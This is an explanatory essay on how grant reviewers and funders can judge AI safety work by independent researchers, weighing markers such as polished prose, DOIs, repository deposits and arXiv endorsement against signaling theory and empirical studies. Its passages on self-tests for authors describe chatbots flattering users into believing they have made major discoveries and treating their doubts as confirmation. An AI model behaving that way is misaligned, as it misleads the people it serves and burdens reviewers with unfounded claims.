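# How reviewers and funders can tell substantive AI safety work from inflated credibility signals

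## What credibility signals are and when they carry information

AI safety research is the study of how to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing serious harm. Its best-known branch, alignment, aims to make AI systems act according to human values. Researchers in other branches try to work out how a model computes its answers (interpretability), test models for dangerous abilities (evaluations), or design rules and institutions for the technology (governance). Much of this work happens at AI companies, universities and non-profits such as Apollo Research and Redwood Research. A good part of the rest comes from independent researchers, who have no university, laboratory or institute to vouch for them.

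There are so many of them partly because the field is easier to enter than to find a job in. *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (Larkin, 2026) lists funded training programmes for outsiders, most of which require neither a PhD nor earlier publications. But places are scarce. Applications to MATS, one of the main programmes, grew about twentyfold in three years, and its admission rate is now close to Harvard's, according to *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*, by the AI news outlet Transformer. Garg compared the projects on offer at four such programmes in *AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships*, after months of mostly unsuccessful applications. Applicants who are turned down can still do research alone and publish it online.

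Even well-established researchers often skip journals. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, told Transformer that the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, which is a long time in AI. Machine learning researchers of all kinds therefore post preprints, which are papers made public before or without peer review. Many alignment researchers post on LessWrong, a discussion forum, or on its more selective offshoot, the AI Alignment Forum. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, has collected the reasons non-academic safety researchers give for avoiding the usual venues. Some say everyone they want to talk to already works with them, and others say they do not know how to write a machine learning paper. The lack of a journal article is therefore weak evidence about a researcher in this field, and weaker than it would be in chemistry.

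People still have to decide whom to fund, publish or admit, usually quickly. Grantmakers investigate funding requests and recommend or make grants. They matter a great deal in this field because US federal agencies have shown little interest in alignment research. Conference reviewers read dense papers without pay. LessWrong's moderators check a new user's first post before it goes live. When they began publishing rejected posts, they wrote in *[New] Rejected Content Section* that their judgment is fallible and that they often disagree with each other. US immigration officers, who will seldom know the field, decide whether a researcher has "extraordinary ability", the test for the permanent EB-1A and temporary O-1A categories.

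Acquaintance makes the decision much easier. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who had recently vetted applicants for a new team, told Transformer that a known person needs only a message, whereas a stranger prompts the thought "now I have to vet you". A stranger's file consists largely of credibility signals: observable markers that a reviewer takes as evidence of the quality of work not yet examined. The common ones are these:

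- **Polished writing:** fluent, well-formatted text in the manner of a research paper.
- **A repository deposit:** a copy of the paper, data or code on a website where authors upload their own work, usually after light screening and no peer review.
- **A DOI (digital object identifier):** a permanent registered name for a document or dataset.
- **A journal or conference publication:** a venue's decision to accept the paper, normally after other researchers have reviewed it.
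- **A citation count:** the number of other documents that refer to the work.
- **A provisional patent application:** a US filing that secures a date for up to twelve months and that no examiner assesses.
- **A technology readiness level (TRL):** a rating from 1 to 9 of how far a technology's developers have demonstrated it, from basic principle to proven use.

Reviewers are looking for substantive work, meaning work that makes a checkable claim relevant to AI safety and supports it with evidence or argument that survives expert scrutiny. Credibility markers are distinct from the work itself, and whether a marker is evidence of substantive work depends on who can obtain it and how hard it is for them to get.

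### Spence's model

The standard account of this problem is the economist Michael Spence's *Job Market Signaling* (1973), which considers an employer who cannot observe how productive applicants are before hiring them. The employer can see some attributes that applicants cannot change, such as age, which Spence calls indices, and others that they can change at a cost, such as education, which he calls signals. Spence expected the model to cover admissions, promotions and loans as well as jobs, and a grant application from a stranger has the same structure. He also assumes that applicants come to the market too seldom to build a reputation for honest reporting, which fits the stranger especially well, so a funder has to rely on the cost of the signal instead of on reputation.

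A signal separates strong candidates from weak ones when

cost to a strong candidate < benefit of holding the signal < cost to a weak candidate.

A signal carries information when strong candidates find it worth obtaining and weak candidates do not. In Spence's worked example, weak workers are worth 1 to the employer and strong workers are worth 2. A quantity *y* of education costs a weak worker *y* and a strong worker *y*/2. Suppose the employer pays 2 to anyone with at least *T* units of education and 1 to everyone else, so that reaching *T* raises a worker's pay by 1. Weak workers won't get the education if *T* is above 1, while strong workers, whose cost is *T*/2, will get it if *T* is below 2. Any threshold between 1 and 2 therefore sorts the two groups perfectly, even though the education teaches them nothing. Raising the threshold within that range increases the cost to strong workers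 without improving the sorting.

Stafford's *When trusted signals collapse* borrows a shorter version of the rule from evolutionary biology, that a reliable signal must cost fakers more than it costs the honest. This is necessary but, as Spence shows, not enough, because the benefit must also be more than the cost to the honest and less than the cost to fakers. If a marker is worth a visa or a year's salary, even a high cost may not deter weak candidates.

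Signals can also persist after they have stopped carrying information. Spence describes an employer who assumes that anyone without a credential is weak and treats everyone with it as average. If half of all workers are weak and worth 1, and the rest are worth 2, the average is 1.5, so a worker without the credential loses 0.5. Weak and strong workers alike will then obtain the credential if it costs less than 0.5. Because every candidate has it, the employer learns nothing from it and never tests the belief that people without it are weak. A review process that expects every applicant to have a DOI could end up in the same state.

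In Spence's labour market model, employers eventually see how their hires perform and correct their beliefs. Reviewers of research get much less feedback. A visa officer rarely learns how a petitioner's research turned out, and a grantmaker rarely learns what a rejected applicant would have done with the money. Mistaken beliefs about a marker can therefore last longer among reviewers than they would among the employers in the model.

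### When the cost falls for everyone

At a threshold of 1.5 in the same example, the signal costs a strong worker 0.75 and a weak worker 1.5, so only strong workers acquire it. If a new tool halves everyone's costs, the weak worker's cost drops to 0.75, which is less than the benefit of 1, and both groups acquire the signal. Employers can restore the sorting by doubling the threshold to 3, since the thresholds that work now lie between 2 and 4. The signal then costs a strong worker 0.75 again, so the tool has saved strong workers nothing because they need twice as much of the signal.

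Asking for more of a signal works only under two conditions. First, the signal must still cost strong candidates less than weak ones. Spence notes that if the two groups face identical costs, education can never carry information in equilibrium. Second, the signal must come in fine enough steps. If workers can obtain only one unit of education or three, then in the original example one unit is too little to set strong workers apart and three units cost them more than they gain. Several of the markers above have trouble meeting this second condition. For example, a document either has a DOI or does not, so a reviewer cannot ask for a more demanding one.

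Vaccari (2026), in *The Market for AI-Assisted Signaling*, models how AI assistance changes the effort needed to produce a signal. AI saves weaker senders more effort than stronger ones, so the gap between them narrows. Over some range of quality, a weak sender using AI can even produce a better document with less effort than a strong sender working without it. Strong senders then have to produce something far better to stand out. When that takes more effort than recognition is worth, strong and weak senders can end up submitting the same thing and receiving the same assessment, which economists call pooling. The model's remedy is a "hard signal", evidence for which AI is a poor substitute, such as a supervised work trial. Vaccari assumes, without testing it, that strong senders have a larger advantage in effort when producing hard signals. The assumption is plausible for a work trial, but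 trials also take up the reviewer's time, and the model accordingly caps how much hard evidence each sender can supply.

Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, estimated the effect of losing a signal in the market for coding jobs on Freelancer.com. Proposals tailored to the job stopped predicting successful work there once large language models (LLMs) could write them. Galdin and Silbert fitted a version of Spence's model to data from before that change, then simulated the same market without written signals. Employers in the simulation hired workers from the top fifth of ability 19% less often and workers from the bottom fifth 14% more often. Other visible traits, such as a worker's reputation on the platform, explained only about 3% of the variation in ability, so employers had little else to judge by. Part of the effect came from price competition, which grant review mostly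 lacks, so the percentages should not be applied there. But when a signal fails in grant review, the main losers are probably also strong candidates who have no other way to show their ability.

Gatekeepers under pressure may also reject a whole category of work. SocArXiv, a repository for social science papers, stopped accepting most submissions about AI for about three months, starting in November 2025. Its director, Cohen (2026), explained that this was partly to relieve its moderators. Such a rule saves labour but excludes good papers along with bad ones.

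### Likelihood ratios

Spence described hiring as a passage "from prior to posterior", which is the language of Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence. The rule is simplest in terms of odds:

odds after seeing the marker = odds before × likelihood ratio.

The likelihood ratio is how much more often the signal appears with substantive work than with other work. A ratio of 1 means the signal doesn't change the odds that the work is substantive. Spence's cost condition determines the ratio. When the signal is too hard for weak candidates to get, few of them have it and the ratio is high. As it becomes easier for everyone to get, the ratio falls towards 1.

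The following numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured them. Suppose that 5% of unsolicited submissions are substantive, so the starting odds are 1 to 19. A pool of 10,000 submissions then has 500 substantive ones and 9,500 others. A common marker appears on 80% of the substantive submissions and 60% of the others. A selective marker appears on 60% of the substantive submissions and 3% of the others.

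| | Common marker | Selective marker |
|---|---|---|
| Substantive submissions with the marker | 400 of 500 | 300 of 500 |
| Other submissions with the marker | 5,700 of 9,500 | 285 of 9,500 |
| Likelihood ratio | 1.33 | 20 |
| Chance that a submission with the marker is substantive | 6.6% | 51% |
| Chance that a submission without it is substantive | 2.6% | 2.1% |

A common marker can appear on more of the good submissions than a selective one and still give the reviewer almost no information, because the other submissions carry it nearly as often. Reviewers who look mainly at successful work don't see how common a feature is in the rest, so they may wrongly conclude that a paper is probably good because it has a feature most good papers share.

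The selective marker also has limits. A reviewer who accepted every submission that carried it would accept 300 substantive submissions and 285 that are not substantive, and would reject 200 of the 500 substantive submissions. At these rates, the marker is a good reason to read a submission but does not justify funding it unread.

A marker carries less information when it becomes easier for non-substantive work to obtain. If the share of non-substantive submissions with the selective marker rose from 3% to 30%, and the substantive submissions stayed the same, the likelihood ratio would fall from 20 to 2. The chance that a submission with the marker is substantive would fall from 51% to about 9.5%.

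Several weak markers can add up to stronger evidence, but only if they are independent. Three markers with a likelihood ratio of 1.33 each would raise the chance that the work is substantive from 5% to about 11%. If all three come from a single upload, such as a repository page, a DOI and a formatted citation, the second and third add no information, and the chance rises only to 6.6%. A long list of credentials is worth checking for how many separate judgments lie behind it.

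A marker with a ratio close to 1 is uninformative. It counts against a submission only if the ratio is below 1, meaning that substantive authors hold the marker less often than others do. A reviewer who marks an applicant down for listing a DOI or a provisional patent application needs evidence that this is the case. Without that evidence, the reviewer should set the marker aside and look at the work. How well a reviewer can judge the work depends on expertise. *Signaling to Experts* (Kurlat and Scheuer, 2017) extends Spence's model to employers who also have direct but imperfect information about quality. A grantmaker with technical training is in that position, while most visa officers have to rely on the markers or on other people's opinions.

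### Four cases that look alike

A paper that is on a repository, has a DOI and reports a new method for detecting deception in AI models could have at least four different histories.

The first is honest use, where the author gets a DOI so that others can cite the paper through a stable link, and describes the paper as a preprint. Spence remarks that people who get an education need not think of themselves as signaling, and the same is true of people who get a DOI.

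An author overstates a real marker by describing it as more than it is, for instance by calling an archive deposit a "publication in an international scientific archive" or implying that somebody reviewed it. The paper itself may still be sound. Some applicants picked up the habit from other applications or do not know what the marker means.

In a sincere error, the author believes a result that is wrong. LLMs have made one form of this familiar. *Your LLM-assisted scientific breakthrough probably isn't real* (Eggsyntax, 2025) describes people who become convinced over a long conversation with an LLM that they have made a major discovery, often in a field where they have never published. The model's replies affirm the discovery's importance and may even treat the person's doubts as confirmation. Such a person can describe every credibility signal accurately and still have nothing substantive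 to show. The essay also warns that an LLM's involvement is not in itself a reason to dismiss an idea.

Fraud requires intent to deceive. An author commits it by inventing data, buying a place on a paper from a paper mill (a business that sells ready-made papers or authorship), or paying a citation mill to plant references to their paper in other papers.

The repository page looks the same in all four cases, so a reviewer cannot distinguish them from the page alone. Comparing the applicant's description with the record can expose overstatement, and testing the claim can expose error. A reviewer needs evidence of what the author knew to establish fraud, and one working from a file will rarely have it. But to turn down a grant, the reviewer need only conclude that the application does not show the work to be substantive, and can say so without accusing anyone.

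## Polished writing and AI-generated research text

Fluent technical prose is often the first thing a reviewer notices, and until recently it took effort to produce. *Ignore the Writing* (Kostakos, 2026) describes how the research paper doubled as proof of work. A polished manuscript implied months of labour, and reviewers treated clear prose as a sign of clear thinking. Kostakos argues that reviewers should mostly ignore prose quality now that anyone can get competent academic prose on demand. But elaborate prose has become a mildly bad sign in papers written with an LLM, so it still carries some information. Ignoring it would be right if its likelihood ratio were about 1.

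### Complex prose and publication

Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, examined 2.1 million preprints posted to arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN between January 2018 and June 2024. To detect LLM use, they took pre-2023 abstracts as samples of human writing, had GPT-3.5 rewrite them, and compared how often each word appeared in the two versions. They classified a later abstract as LLM-assisted if its vocabulary was close enough to the rewritten set, and counted an author as an LLM adopter from their first such paper onwards.

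Authors who adopted LLMs went on to post 36% more papers on arXiv, 53% more on bioRxiv and 60% more on SSRN than similar authors who had not. The gain ranged from 23.7% for arXiv authors with Caucasian names at institutions in English-speaking countries to 89.3% for bioRxiv authors with Asian names at Asian institutions. This pattern is consistent with LLMs saving the most effort for people who find writing in English hardest, many of whom do good research.

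The study then tested whether complex writing still correlated with quality. It measured complexity by combining sentence length with syllables per word, and used publication in a peer-reviewed venue by June 2024 as a proxy for the quality of preprints from 2023 or later. More complex writing correlated with a higher chance of publication among human-written papers but a lower chance among LLM-assisted ones. The same was true of promotional language. One possible explanation, which the study does not test, is that complexity in an LLM-assisted paper partly reflects how much of the model's text the author left unedited.

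Publication by June 2024 is a rough measure of quality, because a preprint posted that spring had little time to get through review. Kusumegi and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis on all 7,243 submissions to the 2024 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine learning conference, using reviewers' scores instead, and found the same reversal. This replication is the part of the study closest to AI safety, because the estimates of output left out the core AI fields.

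Kusumegi and colleagues do not claim to have shown causation. Researchers choose when to start using an LLM, and some may do so because they already have several papers to write up. The detection method covered only abstracts, could not identify which co-author had used the model, and almost certainly missed text that authors had edited heavily. Careful LLM users may therefore have been classified as "human", so the reversal is best read as a finding about detectable LLM prose. The data also predate the reasoning models that researchers use now.

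More recent figures come from the management journal *Organization Science*, whose editors ran Pangram, a commercial AI-text detector, on 6,957 submissions from a five-year period. WashU's *Analysis reveals AI’s impact on research, journals* reports that submissions have risen 42% since the release of ChatGPT while quality has fallen. Carrigan's *Using LLMs to help you write papers doesn’t help you get them published* quotes the editors' finding that only 3.2% of papers with at least 70% AI text were invited to revise and resubmit, less than a third of the rate for papers with little AI text. The editors probably did not know which papers were AI-written when they made these decisions. Heavy AI writing was a bad sign at this journal, but papers with 15% to 30% AI text did slightly better than average.

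### Tailored applications on Freelancer.com

Applicants can also use AI to write grant applications, which resemble job applications more than they resemble papers. Two studies of Freelancer.com measured what happened when LLMs made it easy to tailor an application to a job.

Galdin and Silbert, whose simulation of hiring without written signals appears above, first estimated how much employers would pay for tailored proposals. Before LLMs, making a proposal one standard deviation more tailored improved a worker's chances as much as bidding $25.67 less, on jobs where bids ran from $30 to $250. By 2024, the same increase in tailoring was worth $14.85.

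Even before LLMs, employers in the study placed no measurable value on a set of generic qualities that included clear English and a professional tone. They paid for signs that the worker had read the job post and understood the task. Once LLMs arrived, tailoring a proposal to the job stopped predicting success. The time a worker spent on the proposal still predicted whether they would finish the job with a five-star rating, but employers could no longer infer that effort from the text.

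Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, studied more than five million cover letters sent in 2023 on a job platform that launched its own AI writing tool that year. They measured how tailored each letter was by the keywords it shared with the job post. After the launch, the correlation between tailoring and callbacks (private messages from the employer) fell by 51% according to the 2025 version of the paper, and by 52% according to a November 2026 revision. Workers used the tool for 16.8% of letters, but the correlation also fell for letters written without it. Employers could not see who had used the tool, so they discounted everyone's tailoring. The correlation between callbacks and workers' reputation scores rose by 22%, which may favour established workers over newcomers.

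The studies differ on how much harm followed. In Galdin and Silbert's simulation, wages fall by 5%. Cui and colleagues found no change in wages or total hiring in the months after the launch, though they call this result preliminary. The results are compatible, since the simulation describes an extreme case and the real market had only begun to adjust.

Research reviewers probably also discount everyone's writing. If they cannot tell which applicants used an LLM, they will give less credit even to those who wrote every word themselves. They probably also rely more on reputation. Kusumegi and colleagues expect editors to lean more on authors' pedigree and affiliation, which would hurt independent researchers most because they have neither.

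The comparison with freelance proposals breaks down because a research paper contains much of the work itself. Before LLMs, workers on Freelancer.com spent an average of about a minute and a half on a proposal, which mattered mainly as a sign of work the employer could not yet see. A reviewer can follow a paper's argument, run its code or look for its data, whoever wrote the sentences. Reviewers who check these things should therefore be hurt less than those who skim when polish stops being a useful signal.

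### How the forums responded

LessWrong's moderators set their first rules in 2025, in *Policy for LLM Writing on LessWrong*. First-time writers could not submit any AI-written text. Established users could if they added significant value, vouched for everything in the post and spent at least one minute per 50 words. The time requirement restored some of the effort that LLMs had removed, but moderators had no obvious way to check compliance. They also told users to avoid the typical style of an AI assistant. In practice this amounted to a ban on AI writing, which they enforced fairly consistently on new users and very inconsistently on existing ones.

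LessWrong's moderators revised the site's LLM policy in March 2026, in *New LessWrong Editor! (Also, an update to our LLM policy.)*. Authors must now put any text that an LLM wrote or substantially edited into a block labelled with the model's name. Light edits, code and help with research are exempt. Software rejects a post if the text outside those blocks scores above a threshold on an AI detector, whether the author is new or established. A newcomer's post that consists mostly of labelled AI text is still unlikely to be approved.

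The revised policy treats writing as testimony. When an author states a claim with confidence, readers assume that the author believes it and can explain it. An LLM editing a draft may change a claim by adding a qualifier or swapping a word, often without the author noticing. This argument would apply even if the model wrote better than the author.

Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, objected that the rule as written seemed to cover several widely read posts that Nanda had dictated, run through an LLM and then edited by hand. Moderators replied that the posts were fine and that the detector would not have flagged them. They were less willing to let authors judge whether they stood behind every sentence, because even experienced users often got this wrong. For reviewers, the exchange illustrates that two people who both "use an LLM to write" can contribute very different amounts of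 thought.

*Your LLM-assisted scientific breakthrough probably isn’t real* gives two examples of moderators' reasons for rejecting a post. One is that the author is probably in an "LLM sycophancy trap", a conversation in which the model praises whatever the user proposes. This is a guess about how the author came to believe the idea. The other is a rule against posts that an LLM wrote or did much of the work on, which concerns only how the author produced the text. Neither reason shows that the claim is false, so a funder who comes across a rejected post should not treat the rejection as a technical review.

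The Effective Altruism (EA) Forum, a related site that also carries AI safety work, at first asked authors to disclose AI writing themselves. Some people who had used AI only for research added needless notices, while some low-effort AI posts opened with an assurance that the author had substantially edited and endorsed the text. A careless author can give that assurance as easily as a careful one, and in Spence's model such a signal carries no information.

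In July 2026 the forum's moderators replaced disclosure with automatic labels. Pangram now scores each post, and the site labels it partly, mostly or almost entirely AI-written, or leaves it unlabeled. The moderators set the boundaries so that some posts with a little AI text get no label. Authors can see the label before posting, and can dispute it. The preview is fair to honest authors, but it also lets others reword a post until the label disappears.

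### What AI-text detectors can establish

Both policies depend on detectors, which have improved considerably. In June 2026 the research organisation Epoch AI tested three of them on 495 passages that people had published before 2022. Pangram and another commercial detector, GPTZero, flagged none, while Originality.ai flagged 19. The true false-alarm rate for the first two could still be as high as about 0.6%, but a larger test of Pangram suggests a lower rate. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) reports that a newer version of Pangram flagged two of 20,100 older web pages.

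Earlier research found that detectors often mistook non-native writers' English for AI text, but the risk of a false alarm now depends heavily on the detector. Park, Jeong and Kim (2026), in *Style as a Confound*, tested 13 publicly available detectors on academic manuscripts by non-native speakers. On manuscripts from before ChatGPT, the false alarm rate ranged from 0% for one detector to 100% for another. Professional editing by a human raised the rate for some detectors and lowered it for others.

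That study did not include Pangram or GPTZero. In *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026) ran GPTZero on 7,462 applications to a US master's programme and found no sign that it produced more false alarms for international applicants or for those who had taken an English test. Pangram, which sells its detector, reports a false alarm rate of 0.032% on non-native English. A reviewer who pastes an applicant's text into a free detector may therefore be using a far worse one than the forums use.

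Non-native writers face a more serious problem when they ask an LLM to improve their prose. In *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026) took 642 published abstracts and had an LLM either polish each one or write a new one from the body of the article. They also ran these abstracts through a "humanizer", a program that rewords AI text to evade detection. The table combines their results for abstracts from 2013 to 2015 with Epoch AI's.

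| Text | Flagged by Pangram | Flagged by GPTZero | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human passages from before 2022 | 0% | 0% | Epoch AI |
| AI text from a short prompt | 100% | 99% | Epoch AI |
| AI text imitating a particular scientist's style | 75% | 76% | Epoch AI |
| Human abstracts, unaltered | 0% | 0% | Karr and colleagues |
| Human abstracts polished by an LLM | 64% | 38% | Karr and colleagues |
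| New abstracts written by an LLM from the article | 97% | 84% | Karr and colleagues |
| LLM versions after a humanizer | 1.5% | 4% | Karr and colleagues |

A flag from Pangram is strong evidence that an LLM shaped the wording, but weak evidence about who did the thinking. In one study, Pangram flagged 97% of the abstracts that an LLM wrote from scratch and 64% of those it only polished, so a flag was only 1.5 times as likely for the first group. For abstracts from 2023 to 2025, the ratio was 1.2. The polishing prompt asked for more than grammar corrections, and the study did not test translation, so lighter edits might be flagged less often. A clean result is also hard to interpret, because an author who wants to hide AI text can run it through a humanizer.

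Reviewers who rely on their own judgment are worse at identifying AI-written text than the commercial detectors. Isley and colleagues gave admissions officers a roughly even mix of AI-written and human essays. Of the essays the officers thought more likely to be AI-written, GPTZero classified 68% that way, so an officer's suspicion only about doubled the odds that an essay was AI-written. The officers also gave lower marks to essays they suspected, even after the researchers adjusted for writing quality. A grant reviewer who did the same would mark down some applicants for using AI when they hadn't.

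### Self-tests for authors

Two advice posts from 2025 address authors who may have fooled themselves. *So You Think You've Awoken ChatGPT* lists warning signs: the chatbot has chosen a name for itself, helped the user discover a new framework for AI alignment (often involving evolution or recursion), told the user that they are among the first to understand it, or suggested posting on LessWrong.

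According to the post, a model's praise is poor evidence because developers train chatbots partly on what people rate highly, and the models are very good at inferring what a particular user wants to hear. Almost any coherent idea therefore gets a favourable review. Asking the model to be "brutally honest" is no more useful, because it then reviews everything harshly. Both kinds of review have a likelihood ratio close to 1.

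The post advises authors to write the idea down without any AI help, starting with a few sentences, and show it to other people. It gives the same advice to people writing in a second language, arguing that LessWrong readers forgive broken English more readily than LLM style. This is probably sound advice for getting past the site's moderators, but it burdens non-native speakers the most.

*Your LLM-assisted scientific breakthrough probably isn’t real* adds some warning signs in the text itself, such as newly coined terms and words like "recursive", "fractal", "quantum" and "emergent". It then sets out three steps:

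1. Give the work to a leading model that has no memory of earlier conversations, without saying whose it is, and ask for a critical analysis. Decide beforehand how much weight the answer will get.
2. State a specific, testable hypothesis, publicly register what it predicts, and run an experiment that could prove it wrong.
3. Write the shortest and clearest version possible, with links to the registration, the raw data and the analysis, and ask for feedback.

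The opening step seems to conflict with the other post's warning that models cannot judge ideas. Starting a fresh conversation should help by removing the model's main clues about what the user hopes to hear, but the post gives no error rate for the test. The experiment is much better evidence, because its result doesn't depend on how persuasive the author is. The commenter Charlie Steiner objected that plenty of good science, including observational studies and theories that explain existing results, has no hypothesis or experiment of this kind. Steiner would instead ask whether the author knows the state of the field and has done the hard work of making the idea useful to other scientists. The post's author largely agreed, but feared that anyone who had been fooled would use the exceptions as an excuse.

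Reviewers can use the steps more safely than the warning signs, because they can inspect a registered prediction and raw data directly. Words like "emergent" have ordinary technical uses, and nobody has measured how often they appear in good alignment papers.

### When the AI's result is real

Some of this advice is out of date. *So You Think You've Awoken ChatGPT* said that LLMs stop being reliable when a user tries to do something original. AI systems have since produced new mathematics that computers have checked step by step, so reviewers can no longer infer that a result is wrong or trivial just because an AI wrote it.

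AI authorship can still be informative before anyone has examined the work. If the *Organization Science* figures generalize, a mostly AI-written paper by a stranger is less likely than average to be good, and a reviewer with a thousand submissions might reasonably read it after the others. Once the reviewer has run the code and reproduced the main result, it should hardly matter to their judgment of that result whether AI wrote the text. It may still matter to a funding decision, because a grant pays for what the applicant will do next, and a paper that a model largely produced shows little about what the applicant can do.

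## Repositories and DOIs

An independent researcher can upload a finished paper to a repository and get a DOI the same day, usually for free. A visa officer or a grantmaker from another field may mistake the listing and the DOI for official recognition, but depositing a paper involves little checking.

### From upload to search result

The author first opens an account, which anyone can do on Zenodo, a general repository run by the physics laboratory CERN. But SocArXiv's *Moderation Policy* requires a public profile on ORCID, a registry that gives each researcher a permanent number, and the name on the profile must match the one on the paper. Since anyone can register with ORCID, a match shows a consistent identity but doesn't show that the author is qualified. The author then uploads the file and enters the title, the authors' names and a description.

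Repositories differ most in how they screen submissions. At arXiv, where most machine learning papers first appear, hundreds of volunteer experts check that a submission fits its subject area and is likely to interest professional researchers. If a moderator sees no problem, they do nothing and the paper goes up, according to arXiv's *Volunteer Moderators*. SocArXiv's moderators also search the internet to see whether someone else has claimed the work. Zenodo states in *What content is not suitable for Zenodo?* that it "does not assess the scientific correctness or quality of submissions", and leaves that to peer reviewers and expert communities.

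The repository then registers a DOI, a unique string of characters that an agency such as DataCite or Crossref keeps on record with information about the document (bioRxiv, *Understanding DOIs for preprints*, 2025). DataCite's *Creating DOIs with the REST API* lists the minimum information: a creator, a title, a publisher, a year, a resource type and the web address the DOI leads to. None of these fields concerns quality or peer review. Registration can also be automatic. On the preprint servers EarthArXiv and EcoEvoRxiv, software checks every 30 minutes for papers that lack a DOI and creates one (eScholarship, 2025).

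A DOI guarantees a permanent identifier and a public record of what somebody registered, but not that the document is correct or that the named authors wrote it. The link can also fail if the organisation behind it stops maintaining the page. *Millions of research papers at risk of disappearing from the Internet* quotes a news report in which Mikael Laakso, who studies scholarly publishing, calls it a "blind assumption" that anything with a DOI will be there forever.

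The first part of a DOI, called the prefix, shows which organisation a registration agency assigned it to. Zenodo's is 10.5281 and arXiv's is 10.48550, so a reviewer can often tell from the DOI alone that something listed as a publication is a repository deposit.

Search engines such as Google Scholar then find the page and list it alongside journal articles. This step is also automatic, and researchers have tested it by uploading fictional papers to preprint servers. A weak author can get a DOI as easily as a strong one, so its likelihood ratio should be close to 1.

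The table compares Zenodo and arXiv with three other sites. SSRN is a repository best known for social science and law. The Open Science Framework (OSF) is a platform that hosts SocArXiv and other preprint servers, and ResearchGate is a social network for researchers.

| | Who may post | What moderators look at | DOI | Removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zenodo | Anyone with an account | Misuse such as spam, not correctness | Yes, through DataCite | Zenodo can remove or label a record |
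| arXiv | Authors whom arXiv or an established author has endorsed | Subject area, scholarly standards, likely interest | Automatic, through DataCite | Withdrawal notice; earlier versions stay readable |
| SSRN | Anyone with an account | Whether the paper is scholarly and complete | Automatic after screening, through Crossref | Withdrawal notice replaces the paper |
| OSF | Anyone with an account; each server adds its own rules | Depends on the server; SocArXiv checks authorship, subject and minimal content | Yes, for preprints | SocArXiv rarely approves withdrawals |
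| ResearchGate | Members | No moderation before posting | On request, for unpublished work | Members can take down their own files |

DOI links on a CV are worth opening, because a valid DOI can lead to a notice that the paper was withdrawn. SSRN's help page *What is a DOI and how does it help my research?* explains that nobody can delete a DOI once SSRN has assigned it. If SSRN withdraws the paper, the DOI leads to a notice instead. SSRN may do this after a journal retracts the published version, according to the *SSRN Retraction and Removal Policy*. OSF links are worth opening too, because papers that SocArXiv's moderators reject stay on OSF without the SocArXiv label.

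### Endorsement on arXiv

Of these sites, arXiv carries the most prestige in AI. Reese Richardson, who studies research integrity at Northwestern University, argues in Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026) that a complete paper on arXiv can itself confer status in computer science. This may be partly because authors new to a field on arXiv need an endorsement.

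An arXiv endorser must have posted a certain number of papers in the subject area between three months and five years earlier. The author sends the endorser a six-character code to enter on a form. arXiv asks endorsers to know the author or see the paper, and to check that the paper suits the subject area. They should refuse an author who doesn't know the basic facts of the field, but they don't have to read the paper in detail or check that it is correct.

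Until January 2026, newcomers could skip this step if they had an institutional email address, which alumni and hospital staff often have. Singh (2025) describes how weak that check had become. Paul Ginsparg, arXiv's founder, and his son asked a chatbot how to publicize a new theory of the universe, without giving it any technical content. In under five minutes it produced a professional-looking paper with figures and references, told them how to submit it to arXiv, and recommended registering with an institutional email.

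Library Learning Space (2026) reports that arXiv now requires first-time authors to get an endorsement from an established author in their field, in order to reduce fraudulent submissions. One exception, according to *Math Endorsement*, is that mathematics authors can still qualify automatically if they have an institutional email and have claimed a paper that a co-author posted.

How much an arXiv endorsement shows depends on who gave it. A thesis supervisor may have read every draft. Monperrus, a computer scientist who gets many requests from strangers, handles these with a three-step protocol that starts with a verified LinkedIn profile. arXiv keeps endorsements private, so a reviewer who wants to know the basis for one has to ask the applicant.

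Endorsement is also easy to get for people who know an arXiv author and hard for people who don't, however good their work is. It therefore partly measures personal connections, which independent researchers tend to lack. One of them complains in *Open Letter* (2026) that arXiv refused to make an exception after the author disclosed a disability. This is the author's own account, posted on Zenodo, which requires no endorsement. For an unaffiliated applicant, having no paper on arXiv is weak evidence of anything.

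### Tighter rules since 2025

The endorsement change was one of several responses to a surge in submissions. arXiv received 40,363 in September 2026, about twice as many as two years earlier, according to Boboris (2026) in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*. Its AI category grew more than sixfold over the same period (Avasthi, 2026). The biomedical servers bioRxiv and medRxiv have not yet seen a comparable surge, according to openRxiv, which runs them, in *How we’re approaching AI at bioRxiv and medRxiv* (2026).

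On 31 October 2025, arXiv's computer science section announced in *Attention Authors* that it would take survey articles and position papers only after a journal or conference had peer-reviewed and accepted them. The rule does not apply to ordinary research papers. The Decoder points out that arXiv had never officially accepted surveys and position papers, though moderators had let them in at their discretion.

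The rule matters in AI safety, where researchers often write surveys and policy arguments. A newer paper of this kind in arXiv's computer science section should have been accepted somewhere after peer review, and a reviewer can ask for evidence of the acceptance. If the paper is only on Zenodo, the author may have had few other places to put it.

In May 2026, arXiv announced a one-year ban for authors who submit LLM output without checking it. A ban requires "incontrovertible evidence", such as references to papers that do not exist or a leftover note from the model telling the author to fill in the real numbers. The Next Web reports that a section chair must confirm each ban and that authors can appeal. arXiv's scientific director, Steinn Sigurðsson, told CERN Courier (2026) that some authors must then submit peer-reviewed work, typically three papers, before arXiv lifts the restriction.

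This rule targets carelessness, so an author who deletes the note and checks the references can still post a worthless paper. arXiv is also unlikely to catch every careless author. Richardson pointed to a study that found nearly 150,000 invented references in papers posted to four repositories in 2025, and doubted that arXiv's staff could judge thousands of cases a year.

Since 1 October 2026, arXiv has limited each author to two new submissions a month and three under consideration at once. Boboris calls this a stopgap. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, said in a statement quoted by Gault (2026) that a small proportion of authors were submitting many low-quality papers and delaying other people's by days or weeks. Avasthi objects that the cap ties the pace of published science to the time volunteers can spare, and that even rejected submissions count towards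 the limit. A productive author may now post a third paper on another site for reasons unrelated to its quality.

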